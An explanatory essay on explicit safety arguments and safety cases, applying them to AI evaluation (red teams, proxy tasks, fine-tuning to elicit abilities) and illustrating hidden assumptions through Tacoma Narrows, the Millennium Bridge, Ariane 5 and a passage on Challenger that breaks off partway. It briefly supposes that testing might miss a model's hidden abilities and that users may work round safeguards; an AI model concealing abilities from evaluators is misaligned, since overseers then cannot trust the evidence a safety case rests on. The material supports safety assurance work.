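# Using explicit safety arguments to find the assumptions that could make an AI system fail

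## What an explicit safety argument is

An explicit safety argument is a written chain of claims, evidence and assumptions that ends in the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written such arguments for decades, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for AI systems. An author who sets out every step from the evidence to the conclusion has to write down what the conclusion depends on, so other people can check those things before anyone uses the system.

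A *claim* here is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 900 metres". *Evidence* is material that supports a claim, such as a test result or an inspection record. An *inference* is the step from one or more statements to another. An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on but does not itself support with evidence. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, publishes a standard for recording these arguments called the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*. It has one symbol for a claim that the author declares without support and another for a claim that still needs support. The distinction is useful because an assumption isn't necessarily a mistake. Every argument has to leave some statements unsupported, and labelling them helps the reader find them.

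### Valid and sound

Suppose someone wants to put 30 kilograms of books on a new wall shelf, and reasons like this:

1. With its screws in brick, the shelf holds any total load up to 40 kilograms.
2. The screws are in brick.
3. The books weigh 30 kilograms.
4. So the shelf will hold the books.

The manufacturer's load test is evidence for the first statement, and the bathroom scales are evidence for the third. The second is an assumption because nobody looked behind the plaster.

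The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The shelf argument is not valid by this definition, because a child who climbs up to reach the top row can bring the shelf down while all three premises remain true. Adding the premise that the shelf carries nothing except the books makes the argument valid.

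A valid argument may still be unsound. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. The University of Colorado's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all philosophy courses are super exciting, all logic courses are philosophy courses, so all logic courses are super exciting. The reasoning is valid, but anyone who has taken a dull philosophy course can reject the first premise. Similarly, if the shelf's screws went into plasterboard, the second premise of the shelf argument is false. Reading the argument is enough to check its validity, but checking its soundness also requires inspecting the wall.

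Most evidence about real systems supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises only give some grounds for it. For example, if forty shelves pass a load test, that gives some grounds for trusting the forty-first. An author can still make a safety argument valid by stating the inductive step as a premise, such as "this shelf performs like the ones in the test". The step is as uncertain as before, but a reviewer can now see it and ask how good the reasons for it are.

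### The conditional form

In general form, a safety argument is a conditional:

**If A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ all hold, the system is safe.**

The A's are all the premises the conclusion depends on, including those with some evidence behind them, since evidence can mislead. If the conditional is true but the system turns out to be unsafe, at least one of the A's must have been false. So the negation of each A is a possible way for the system to fail. For the shelf, the negations are that the load rating is wrong, the screws are in plasterboard, the books are heavier than the scales showed, and a child is on the shelf.

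*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example called an inability argument. It has six premises and concludes that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists strategies for causing the harm and designs proxy tasks that stand in for carrying out those strategies. The developer then trains the system further on examples of these tasks, which is called fine-tuning, and checks whether it can do them.

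| | Premise | What its negation describes |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | The red team has identified strategies by which users or the system could cause the harm | The testers had no realistic route to harm to test against |
| A₂ | A system that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies | The system fails the stand-in task but manages the real one |
| A₃ | The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | The system can already do them |
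| A₄ | Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability at these tasks | The ability is there and the training did not bring it out |
| A₅ | The system stays incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment | A later change supplies the missing ability |
| A₆ | The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the system itself | Somebody finds a strategy that the red team missed |

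Only A₃ reports the outcome of the test. The other premises concern what the testers looked for and what the outcome means. Clymer and colleagues single out A₆ as hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy or to find the best "scaffolding" (extra software that users build around a model to get more out of it). A developer might argue that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or promise to watch for them and reassess, and in either case readers can see that A₆ is the weak point.

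If an assumption is false, the argument no longer supports the safety claim, but the system may still be safe. Screws that missed the brick may have caught a timber stud, and the shelf may hold for thirty years. Similarly, if fine-tuning failed to reveal a model's hidden abilities, those abilities might all be harmless. Concluding that the system is unsafe because A₄ is false is a logical error called denying the antecedent. The false assumption is still a good reason to stop relying on the argument until someone repairs it.

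The conditional form also limits how much confidence an argument can supply. The chance that at least one premise is false can be as high as the sum of each premise's chance of being false. With six premises that are each 99% likely to be true, that chance can be up to 6%, so the argument guarantees only 94% confidence in its conclusion. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment. To meet that threshold from the six premises alone, their chances of being false would have to total less than 0.1%. The actual risk may be far lower than 6%, since a false premise need not lead to a catastrophe, but the developer would have to argue for that separately.

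### Prose, diagrams and proofs

Authors write these arguments at three degrees of formality. The least formal is structured prose, like the numbered lines about the shelf. Anyone can read it and object to it, but an author can also get away with a weak step by writing "therefore".

A stricter form is a diagram with the top-level claim at the top, the sub-claims that support it underneath, and the evidence at the bottom. ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes two such notations as ways to explain how the available evidence supports the top-level claim. Much of their appeal is that a branch with no evidence at the bottom is easy to spot.

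The strictest form of safety argument is a mathematical proof. The author states the premises and the safety property in a formal language, and every step follows a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. A correct proof shows that the argument is valid. For the argument to be sound, someone still has to establish that the real system and its surroundings match the formal premises.

Not every safety argument should aim to be a proof, because a proof needs terms with exact definitions. "The program never writes outside its own memory" can be defined exactly, but "the model gives no harmful advice" so far cannot. In practice, an argument can combine several forms. For example, a proof about one component can be one piece of evidence in an argument that is mostly prose.

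### Safety cases

The best-established kind of explicit safety argument is the *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system.

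Buhl and colleagues show how specific a safety case can be with a sketch for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The scope covers a model open to anyone with a free online account. It includes one margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and another for further training. Once the model's abilities outgrow those margins, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case built on this sketch would be good enough for any real system.

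A safety case differs from a file of test reports in two ways. Its conclusion must be about outcomes, so "we followed the standard" or "we ran the best available tests" is not enough. The system is also presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. A broken assumption therefore matters to a decision even though it doesn't prove the system is dangerous, because the argument that relied on it no longer justifies treating the system as safe.

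A system called "safe" in this context still carries some risk, as every system does. Haddon-Cave (2017) made this point to an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, and he thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled". Haddon-Cave, a judge, had led the inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft that its own safety case described as safe.

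The practice began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* required every nuclear plant to have a licence before it could operate, and a standard condition of the licence required the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

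Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. In 1974 an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, and in 1976 toxic chemicals escaped from a pesticide works at Seveso in Italy. The Seveso accident led to a European directive, and British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers handling certain dangerous substances to write a safety report. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, killing 167 men, offshore operators had to write safety cases too, and railways came under similar rules in 1994. Barrell (1992), then head of the British offshore safety regulator, observed that industry and government often notice what is wrong with the existing controls only after a major accident.

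Safety cases for AI are recent. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", and the company doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release.

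### Checking before use

People learn most of what they know about machines by watching them break. A safety argument is worth making in advance because those failures can kill people and teach only a narrow lesson. Lord Cullen, who had chaired the Piper Alpha inquiry, uses two accidents to show this in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996). In the first, in 1862, the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required every seam to have at least two outlets. The lesson was clear and the remedy fitted in one sentence, but it came only after those deaths and protects miners against very little besides a blocked shaft.

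The Flixborough disaster did not yield one simple lesson. Major accidents often happen when several factors coincide. Cullen reasoned that the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule against the last accident does little to prevent the next. Operators therefore have to identify and control hazards beforehand. For offshore operations, he went further and recommended that an activity be lawful only after the regulator has formally accepted its safety case. Learning from failure works when failures are small and frequent. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, where even the first failure may do unacceptable harm.

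Testing lets a system fail where failure does little harm, but the results cover only the cases tested. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

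Even this modest figure relies on the assumption that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can be false for AI. One is *distribution shift*, where the system is used in conditions that differ from those of the tests. For example, the users of a popular model may together put far more effort into getting round its safeguards than the testers did. The other is what they call *black swans*, inputs that make the system misbehave catastrophically and are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in deployment.

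Concluding that a system is safe because it passed its tests requires the premise that the untested cases do not differ from the tested ones in any way that matters, and that premise needs reasons. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI safety cases tend to skip this reasoning. They point to a published argument that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without crashes are only part of the case. Manufacturers test what a bird strike does to an engine, but as one step among many, and engineers can use the engine's design to explain why the next bird should do no worse than the last. AI developers have much less to base such an explanation on, because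 they train a model rather than design its inner workings, and OpenAI expects new complexity to emerge at each new level of capability. For a frontier model, the premise that connects the tested cases to the untested ones is therefore often itself an assumption.

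## What bridge failures show about forces left out of the calculation

Bridge engineers know the equations that govern how a deck moves, which is the kind of explanation AI developers mostly lack. If engineers know the forces on a bridge, they can calculate what it will do in conditions nobody has tested. But the calculation covers only the forces they include, so every bridge design assumes that no other force matters. That assumption was false for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which broke up in a wind in 1940, and for the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much under its first crowds in 2000 that it closed after two days.

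At both bridges, the force left out of the calculation depended on the deck's movement. The faster the deck moved, the harder the wind or the walkers pushed it in the direction it was already going.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

A guide from the American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT) traces the critical design decisions to Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer from New York. He recommended the length of the main span and the use of plate girders, solid steel walls along the edges of the deck. Moisseiff worked with *deflection theory*, which calculates how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a load as they bend. The theory attributed much of the bridge's stiffness to its heavy cables, so engineers used it to justify long, slender decks. They treated the wind as a steady sideways push and checked that the structure could bear it. Their calculation did not include changes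 in the wind's force as the deck moved.

The bridge opened on 1 July 1940, and its deck moved so noticeably that F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was soon looking for ways to stop the movement. On 7 November, according to the vibration engineer Tom Irvine, a 35-mile-per-hour wind kept the deck oscillating for three hours with an amplitude of about half a metre. The wind then rose to 42 miles per hour, and a support cable snapped at mid-span. The deck began to twist about its long axis once every five seconds, with an amplitude of up to 28 feet (8.5 metres), and the bridge collapsed.

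Physics textbooks long explained the collapse as resonance. A structure resonates when an outside force repeats at the structure's natural frequency, the rate at which it swings after a single push. The textbooks usually attributed this force to vortices, swirls of air that peel off alternately from the top and bottom of a blunt object and push it up and down.

In 1991 two engineers, Billah and Scanlan, rejected this account in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*. Their argument starts from a mismatch of frequencies, summarised in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. The vortices would have come off the deck about once a second, but the deck was twisting once every five seconds, so their pushes would mostly have cancelled over each twist. Resonance with vortices also tends to limit itself as the motion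 grows, so STRUCTURE magazine accepts it as a likely cause of the milder vibrations that people noticed while the bridge was in service, but not of the failure. And resonance should produce a peak at one particular wind speed, but Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* cites a 2003 article by the physicist Bernard Feldman, who found no such peak for the twisting motion.

Billah and Scanlan's own explanation was *flutter*, an oscillation that the moving object itself sustains. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushed the deck further in the direction it was turning. Irvine (2009) gives a simple way to tell this apart from an outside force: if the motion stops, the alternating force disappears too. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces the idea to one equation, which can be written as

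**y″ + b y′ + ω² y = a₁(v) y′**

Here y is the displacement of the deck, y′ its velocity and y″ its acceleration. The natural frequency is ω, in radians per second, and b is the damping, the rate at which friction slows the motion. The term on the right is the wind's contribution, which is proportional to the deck's velocity, with a strength a₁ that depends on the wind speed v. Moving it to the left side leaves a net damping of b − a₁(v), and the amplitude of the oscillation changes over time t in proportion to e^((a₁ − b)t/2). In a light wind a₁ is smaller than b and any movement dies away. Once a₁ exceeds b the net damping is negative, and each swing is larger than the one before until something limits the motion or breaks. The wind doesn't have to push at any particular frequency, because the deck swings at its own.

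*Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) explains that a₁ was large compared with b because the bridge's deck had a squat H-shaped cross-section, which readily sheds a vortex from its leading edge, and little stiffness against twisting. The official report of March 1941 already contained the evidence. For that report, Professor Dunn of Caltech put a model of a section of the deck in a wind tunnel, let it twist, and showed how the damping from the air changed. Scanlan thought too few people had read the report.

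Part of the mechanism remained unexplained even after 1991. Billah and Scanlan held that vortices were essential to the flutter but could not connect them directly to the negative damping. The evidence for negative damping itself is much firmer. Green and Unruh (2006) called it abundant in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*.

### The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The engineering firm Arup designed the Millennium Bridge as a very shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians, with cables alongside the deck. Its three spans are 81, 144 and 108 metres long, and AISC's *Dynamic Results* (2002) gives the deck's width as 4 metres. Up to 100,000 people crossed on the opening day, 10 June 2000, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. The bridge began to sway from side to side, and people held on to the balustrades because they had difficulty walking. Taylor Devices, which made the dampers for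 the later repair, reports sideways accelerations of up to a quarter of gravity.

Arup had checked how the deck would move up and down under a crowd, and that movement matched the prediction. The problem was sideways movement. People walking normally also push sideways with each step, about a tenth as hard as they push vertically. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that before 2000, engineers assumed the sideways pushes of a crowd with no common rhythm would have a negligible effect.

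Pushes with independent timing largely cancel. Together, 750 people walking this way typically push about as hard as 27 (√750) people walking in perfect time. The assumption of independent timing fails if the deck's movement changes how people push.

After the closure, Arup set out to measure whether it did. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two of the firm's engineers, describes the tests. People walked on moving platforms in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton, and from July 2000 crowds walked on the bridge itself, starting with a group of 100. In the bridge tests, a constant number of people walked steadily over one span at a time while instruments recorded the deck's acceleration. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* explains how Arup calculated the walkers' force from these recordings. The engineers already knew the bridge's own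 damping, and when the motion is steady, the walkers must be supplying exactly the energy that damping removes.

The average sideways force from one walker turned out to be proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck:

**F = kV**

Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* recommends setting k at 300 newton-seconds per metre, based on tests between 0.48 and 1.03 hertz (cycles per second). At that value, each walker on a deck moving sideways at 10 centimetres per second pushes it with a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water.

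### The critical number of walkers

*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) presents the full analysis. Its formula for the number of walkers that makes a span unstable comes from comparing the energy the walkers supply with the energy that damping removes.

Suppose a span sways in a half-wave, with the most movement at its centre and none at its ends. Let V be the sideways velocity at the centre. A walker at a place that moves φ times as much as the centre feels a velocity of φV and pushes with a force of kφV. Power is force times velocity, so this walker supplies kφ²V². If the walkers are spread evenly along the span, φ² averages one half, and N walkers together supply

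**½NkV²**

Damping resists the motion with a force that is also proportional to velocity, and it removes

**4πζfMV²**

Here f is the natural frequency of the sway in hertz. M is the *modal mass*, the deck's mass with each part weighted by φ², which is half the span's total mass for a half-wave. The damping ratio ζ is the damping as a fraction of *critical damping*, the least damping that would return a displaced deck to rest without swinging.

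The sway neither grows nor shrinks when the two expressions are equal. V² then cancels, leaving

**N = 8πζfM/k**

Because V² cancels, the critical number of people, N, is the same for a barely perceptible sway as for a large one. Any small movement grows if more than N people are on the span, while damping makes movements die away if there are fewer.

Arup's published figures are enough to work this out for each span. The bridge weighs 2 tonnes per metre, so the modal mass of the 144-metre centre span is 144,000 kilograms, and its lowest sideways frequency is 0.49 hertz. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported a measured damping of about 1% of critical. For the centre span, N = 8π × 0.01 × 0.49 × 144,000 / 300, or about 59 people. The last column of the table uses Arup's lower estimate of the peak density on opening day, 1.3 people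 per square metre.

| Span | Length | Frequency | Modal mass | Critical number | People at opening-day density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 81 m | 1.05 Hz | 81,000 kg | 71 | 421 |
| Centre | 144 m | 0.49 Hz | 144,000 kg | 59 | 749 |
| South | 108 m | 0.77 Hz | 108,000 kg | 70 | 562 |

All three spans were far over the limit. The north span exceeded it by the least and swayed less often than the others. The critical numbers are rough because they were calculated as if each span were a separate half-wave, using a round figure for damping. ScienceAlert gives a threshold of about 165 people for the bridge. Low and Burnton also report that in tests, the sway sometimes needed a trigger, possibly a gust of wind, even after the crowd had passed the critical number. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will come.

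### The repair

Given the formula, Arup's practical options, other than limiting crowds, were to stiffen the deck or add damping. Stiffening had to raise the deck's natural frequencies above about 1.3 hertz, the highest at which the engineers expected walkers to have this effect. For the centre span, that meant nearly tripling the frequency. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the deck would have needed about nine times its stiffness, or more than ten times counting the weight of the added steel. Arup chose to add damping instead.

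The damping the bridge needed depended on the size of the crowd, and Arup designed for 2 people per square metre, or 1,152 on the centre span. Solving the formula for ζ gives kN/(8πfM), which is 19% of critical damping for that crowd. This is close to the engineers' requirement, reported in Ingenia as "over 20%". The repair used 37 dampers that work by forcing fluid through a restriction, most of them under the deck. Dallard and colleagues first tried a few of these on the bridge and found that they performed as calculated. Arup also fitted weights on springs to damp vertical movement. Its own tests had shown no need for them, but other researchers believed that walkers could cause vertical swaying in a similar way.

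### Whether the walkers fell into step

Arup's engineers thought the force grew with the movement because a slight sway makes it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, so more and more people fall into step and their pushes add up. This became a standard example of spontaneous synchronisation.

Belykh and colleagues argue that people fall into step because a bridge is already swaying, rather than causing the sway by walking in step. They collected reports of sideways swaying from about 30 bridges and found little evidence of people walking in step. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, crowds returning from a balloon festival set off two sideways motions of different frequencies at once, and neither frequency matched the average walking rate.

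In their account, walkers feed energy into the deck just by keeping their balance. Suppose two people in mid-step are pushing sideways equally hard in opposite directions, each on a leg that acts like a stiff strut. If the deck moves slightly to the left, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further over and pushes more. This leaves a net push in the direction the deck is moving. Belykh and colleagues found the same effect in three computer models, although the exact threshold depended on how the simulated people placed their feet. At some combinations of walking and swaying frequency, a walker can take energy out of the bridge, but on average walkers put it in.

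Their formula for the critical number is N = −c₀/σ̄, where c₀ is the bridge's own damping coefficient and σ̄ is the average amount that each walker adds to it, which is normally negative. Arup's formula has the same form, with c₀ = 4πζfM and σ̄ = −k/2. The repair was therefore sound even if Arup was wrong about why people push in proportion to the deck's velocity, because Arup sized the dampers from the measured force. The 1.3-hertz limit is less secure. Arup based it on how fast people normally walk, and that reasoning is weaker if walkers don't have to match the bridge's frequency.

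### Shah and Kosoy on proofs and missing forces

In the comments under an online essay, "Clarifying AI Alignment", the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy used the example of a bridge to debate whether anyone could usefully prove an AI system safe. Kosoy favoured building a mathematical theory from which safety guarantees would follow. Shah did not object to theory in general but doubted the guarantees.

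Shah imagined a designer who proves that a bridge will stand by assuming that the forces on it will never exceed some value K. The bridge falls anyway because of resonance. He worried that true assumptions are very hard to find when many things interact in complicated ways. A designer who has never thought of resonance will either fail to prove the bridge safe or rely on false assumptions to do so.

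Kosoy answered that the example doesn't work as stated. A proof that the bridge can't fall while the forces stay below K also rules out a fall through resonance caused by those forces. The designer doesn't need to have heard of resonance, because it follows from the equation of motion of anything that swings. By that equation, a force that varies back and forth at the deck's natural frequency makes it swing 1/(2ζ) times as far as a steady force of the same size would push it, which is 50 times as far for a deck with 1% damping (ζ = 0.01).

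Shah conceded that resonance involves coordinated forces rather than large ones, but maintained that a designer could easily use a model that leaves out resonance and in which the bridge is safe. Kosoy replied that a proof covering all outside forces within stated limits on size and frequency would rule out collapse by resonance, provided those limits were realistic. She accepted that in practice assumptions are often false and engineers just hope they are close enough. When the stakes justify the effort, though, engineers can calculate how much violating each assumption would change the result, then use other knowledge to check that the real violation is small enough for the result to hold.

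They also disagreed about what kind of assumption is easiest to get right. A proof needs mathematical assumptions, such as a limit on how fast a function can change. Informal reasoning can also use assumptions like "a human thinking for a day is safe", and Shah thought this wider choice made it easier to find one that is mostly true. Kosoy thought that this example could be made mathematical. Suppose there were a theorem that a certain neural network can learn any function in some class. If a day of human thought is a function in that class, and is safe in some formal sense, then one could prove that a network trained to imitate it is safe. Shah expected to find some assumption in such an argument implausible.

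Kosoy also argued that nobody can learn to send a spacecraft to Mars by trial and error, because each failure is too expensive. Engineers test the parts on Earth, she said, but they need theory to predict the flight from those tests. Shah agreed that people have to extrapolate from tests but disagreed that they need theorems to do it, since programmers routinely write new code that works without proving anything about it.

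### What the two bridges say about the dispute

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge could have learned from the theory of the 1930s that a force of this kind was possible, but not how strong it would be. By the middle of the decade aircraft engineers could calculate flutter for thin wings, and in 1932 the engineer J. P. Den Hartog had published a simple test for when a steady wind will set a power line swinging. A bridge designer who knew this work could have asked whether the wind might do the same to a deck. Wing theory would not have answered this, because air flows smoothly round a wing but breaks away from an H-shaped deck. Scanlan judged that another engineer, who applied wing theory to Tacoma in 1948, had clearly misapplied it. Engineers had to measure the strength of the force, and they could have done so with Dunn's wind-tunnel model before the bridge opened as well as after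 it fell. The designers could also have learned from the fair number of earlier bridges that wind had destroyed, some of them a century before.

Flutter is also a harder case for Kosoy's kind of proof than resonance. Suppose the designers had measured the wind's force on a motionless model, found pushes about once a second, and assumed there would be none near the deck's twisting frequency of once in five seconds. They could have validly proved from this assumption that the twisting would stay small. But the assumption would have held only while the deck was still, which is the kind of mistake Shah had in mind. A proof that assumed only a limit on the force's size, and allowed any timing, would have covered flutter, because the wind's force on a moving deck would still be below the limit. But it would also have had to allow for the worst possible timing, and many sound designs might not pass.

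In London, the designers could have used the theory of the day to calculate how little sideways force would set the bridge swaying. The equation of motion was elementary, and engineers had known about negative damping for decades. They had even seen this form of it in 1975, when someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. Nobody had published a measurement of the force, but Kosoy's method of calculating how much error an assumption can tolerate doesn't need one. The designers had in effect assumed that k was zero. For 750 people on the centre span, the formula puts the largest value the bridge could tolerate at 8πζfM/N, or about 24 newton-seconds per metre. On a deck moving at 10 centimetres per second, that is a push of 2.4 newtons from each walker, about the weight of a glass of water. That figure would have given a designer good reason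 to find out how hard people really push. The true value of k turned out to be about twelve times larger than the bridge could tolerate.

Theory is still needed to interpret the tests, because the sway has a threshold. Below the critical number of people, a bridge shows almost no sign of trouble, so thousands of quiet crossings by small groups would not have shown how it would behave under a crowd of 2,000. Arup's engineers drew this conclusion themselves, and it supports Kosoy's view that one needs theory to know what a test implies. The tests also support Shah's side, since the value of k came from people walking on the bridge and not from a theory of walking. The repair depended on an informal assumption that the test crowds pushed much as ordinary crowds would. That assumption seems to have held, even though Arup's explanation for the pushing was probably wrong. However, an earlier informal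 assumption, made before the bridge opened, was that the sideways pushes of a crowd cancel out, and it was wrong despite being plausible.

On balance, the evidence from the bridges supports Kosoy's view of how to find out which assumptions matter and Shah's view of how to find out whether they are true. Combining the two approaches this way requires an equation that can include the missing force, so that an engineer can calculate how large the force would have to be to matter. For AI systems, the counterpart of that equation is the theorem, which Kosoy had to ask Shah to suppose existed.

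## What rocket failures show about assumptions carried over from earlier flights

When engineers can't prove that a part will work, they often rely on its track record. If it has flown many times without trouble, they expect it to work on the next flight. As with clean tests, this inference is sound only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. That assumption was false for the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996, and for the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke up during launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

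### Ariane 5, 1996

Ariane 5 lifted off on 4 June 1996 and flew normally for about 30 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that served no purpose on that rocket.

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, whose gyroscopes and accelerometers measure where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system's computer sends these measurements to the main computer, which swivels the engine nozzles. It carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, so one could take over from the other. Their design was practically the same as the one still in use on the older Ariane 4.

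Before a launch, part of the unit's software aligns it by working out which way is down and which way is north. This works only while the rocket stands still, yet the software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share their software. The board presumed that they also thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

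The failure took six steps:

1. The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. It tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion produced an error.
3. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
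4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system.

The design therefore depended on the assumption that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits for as long as the alignment software was running. This was true on Ariane 4, which cannot gain enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds for the value to exceed the limit. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

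The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes computing time, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of capacity, so they protected only four. For the other three, including the horizontal bias, they reasoned that the value was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

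The board also found no mention of this reasoning in the source code, where someone reading the unprotected conversion might have questioned it. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption, but the board wrote that the project's large volume of documents left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

A ground test would have exposed the problem. Engineers can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals that match the predicted flight while a turntable reproduces the rocket's rotation. The supplier tested the unit for environmental conditions more rigorously than Ariane 5 required, but never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification did not include them.

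The project had another chance to find the fault in its simulations of the complete flight, which used a good deal of real equipment. The original plan included the real inertial units, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because the units should already have passed their own tests and partly because the simulator's electronics could not produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate testing, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for a different rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

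The rule that shut down the computers was based on another assumption, that faults are random hardware failures. If one unit breaks at random, an identical spare will probably still work, but a design error is present in both units, so the spare fails too. The board attributed the rule to a view within the programme that software is correct until shown to be at fault. It recommended presuming instead that software is faulty until shown to be correct, as in a safety case.

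Several of the board's recommendations amount to making the safety argument explicit. The board told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the code about values supplied by the equipment and to check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted the specifications to include trajectory data, and wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had done the checks.

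### Challenger, 1986

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. *The Cause of the Accident*, by the presidential Rogers Commission, attributes the Challenger accident to the destruction of the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster.

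According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, the contractor Morton Thiokol adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced, to save money and avoid new design problems. But in the Titan's joints, tightly fitting insulation held back the gas, and the single O-ring was not intended to take the main force of the pressure. The shuttle's O-rings did take it, with only putty in front of them. Thiokol had also lengthened part of the joint to make room for a second ring, which made that part bend more easily. The Titan's good record was therefore weak evidence about the shuttle's joint.

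Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not believe the result would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests. Marshall's managers did not accept until 1982 that the second ring stopped working as a backup once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure.

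Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a ring that was 0.280 inches thick. Damage appeared again on later flights, and each time NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

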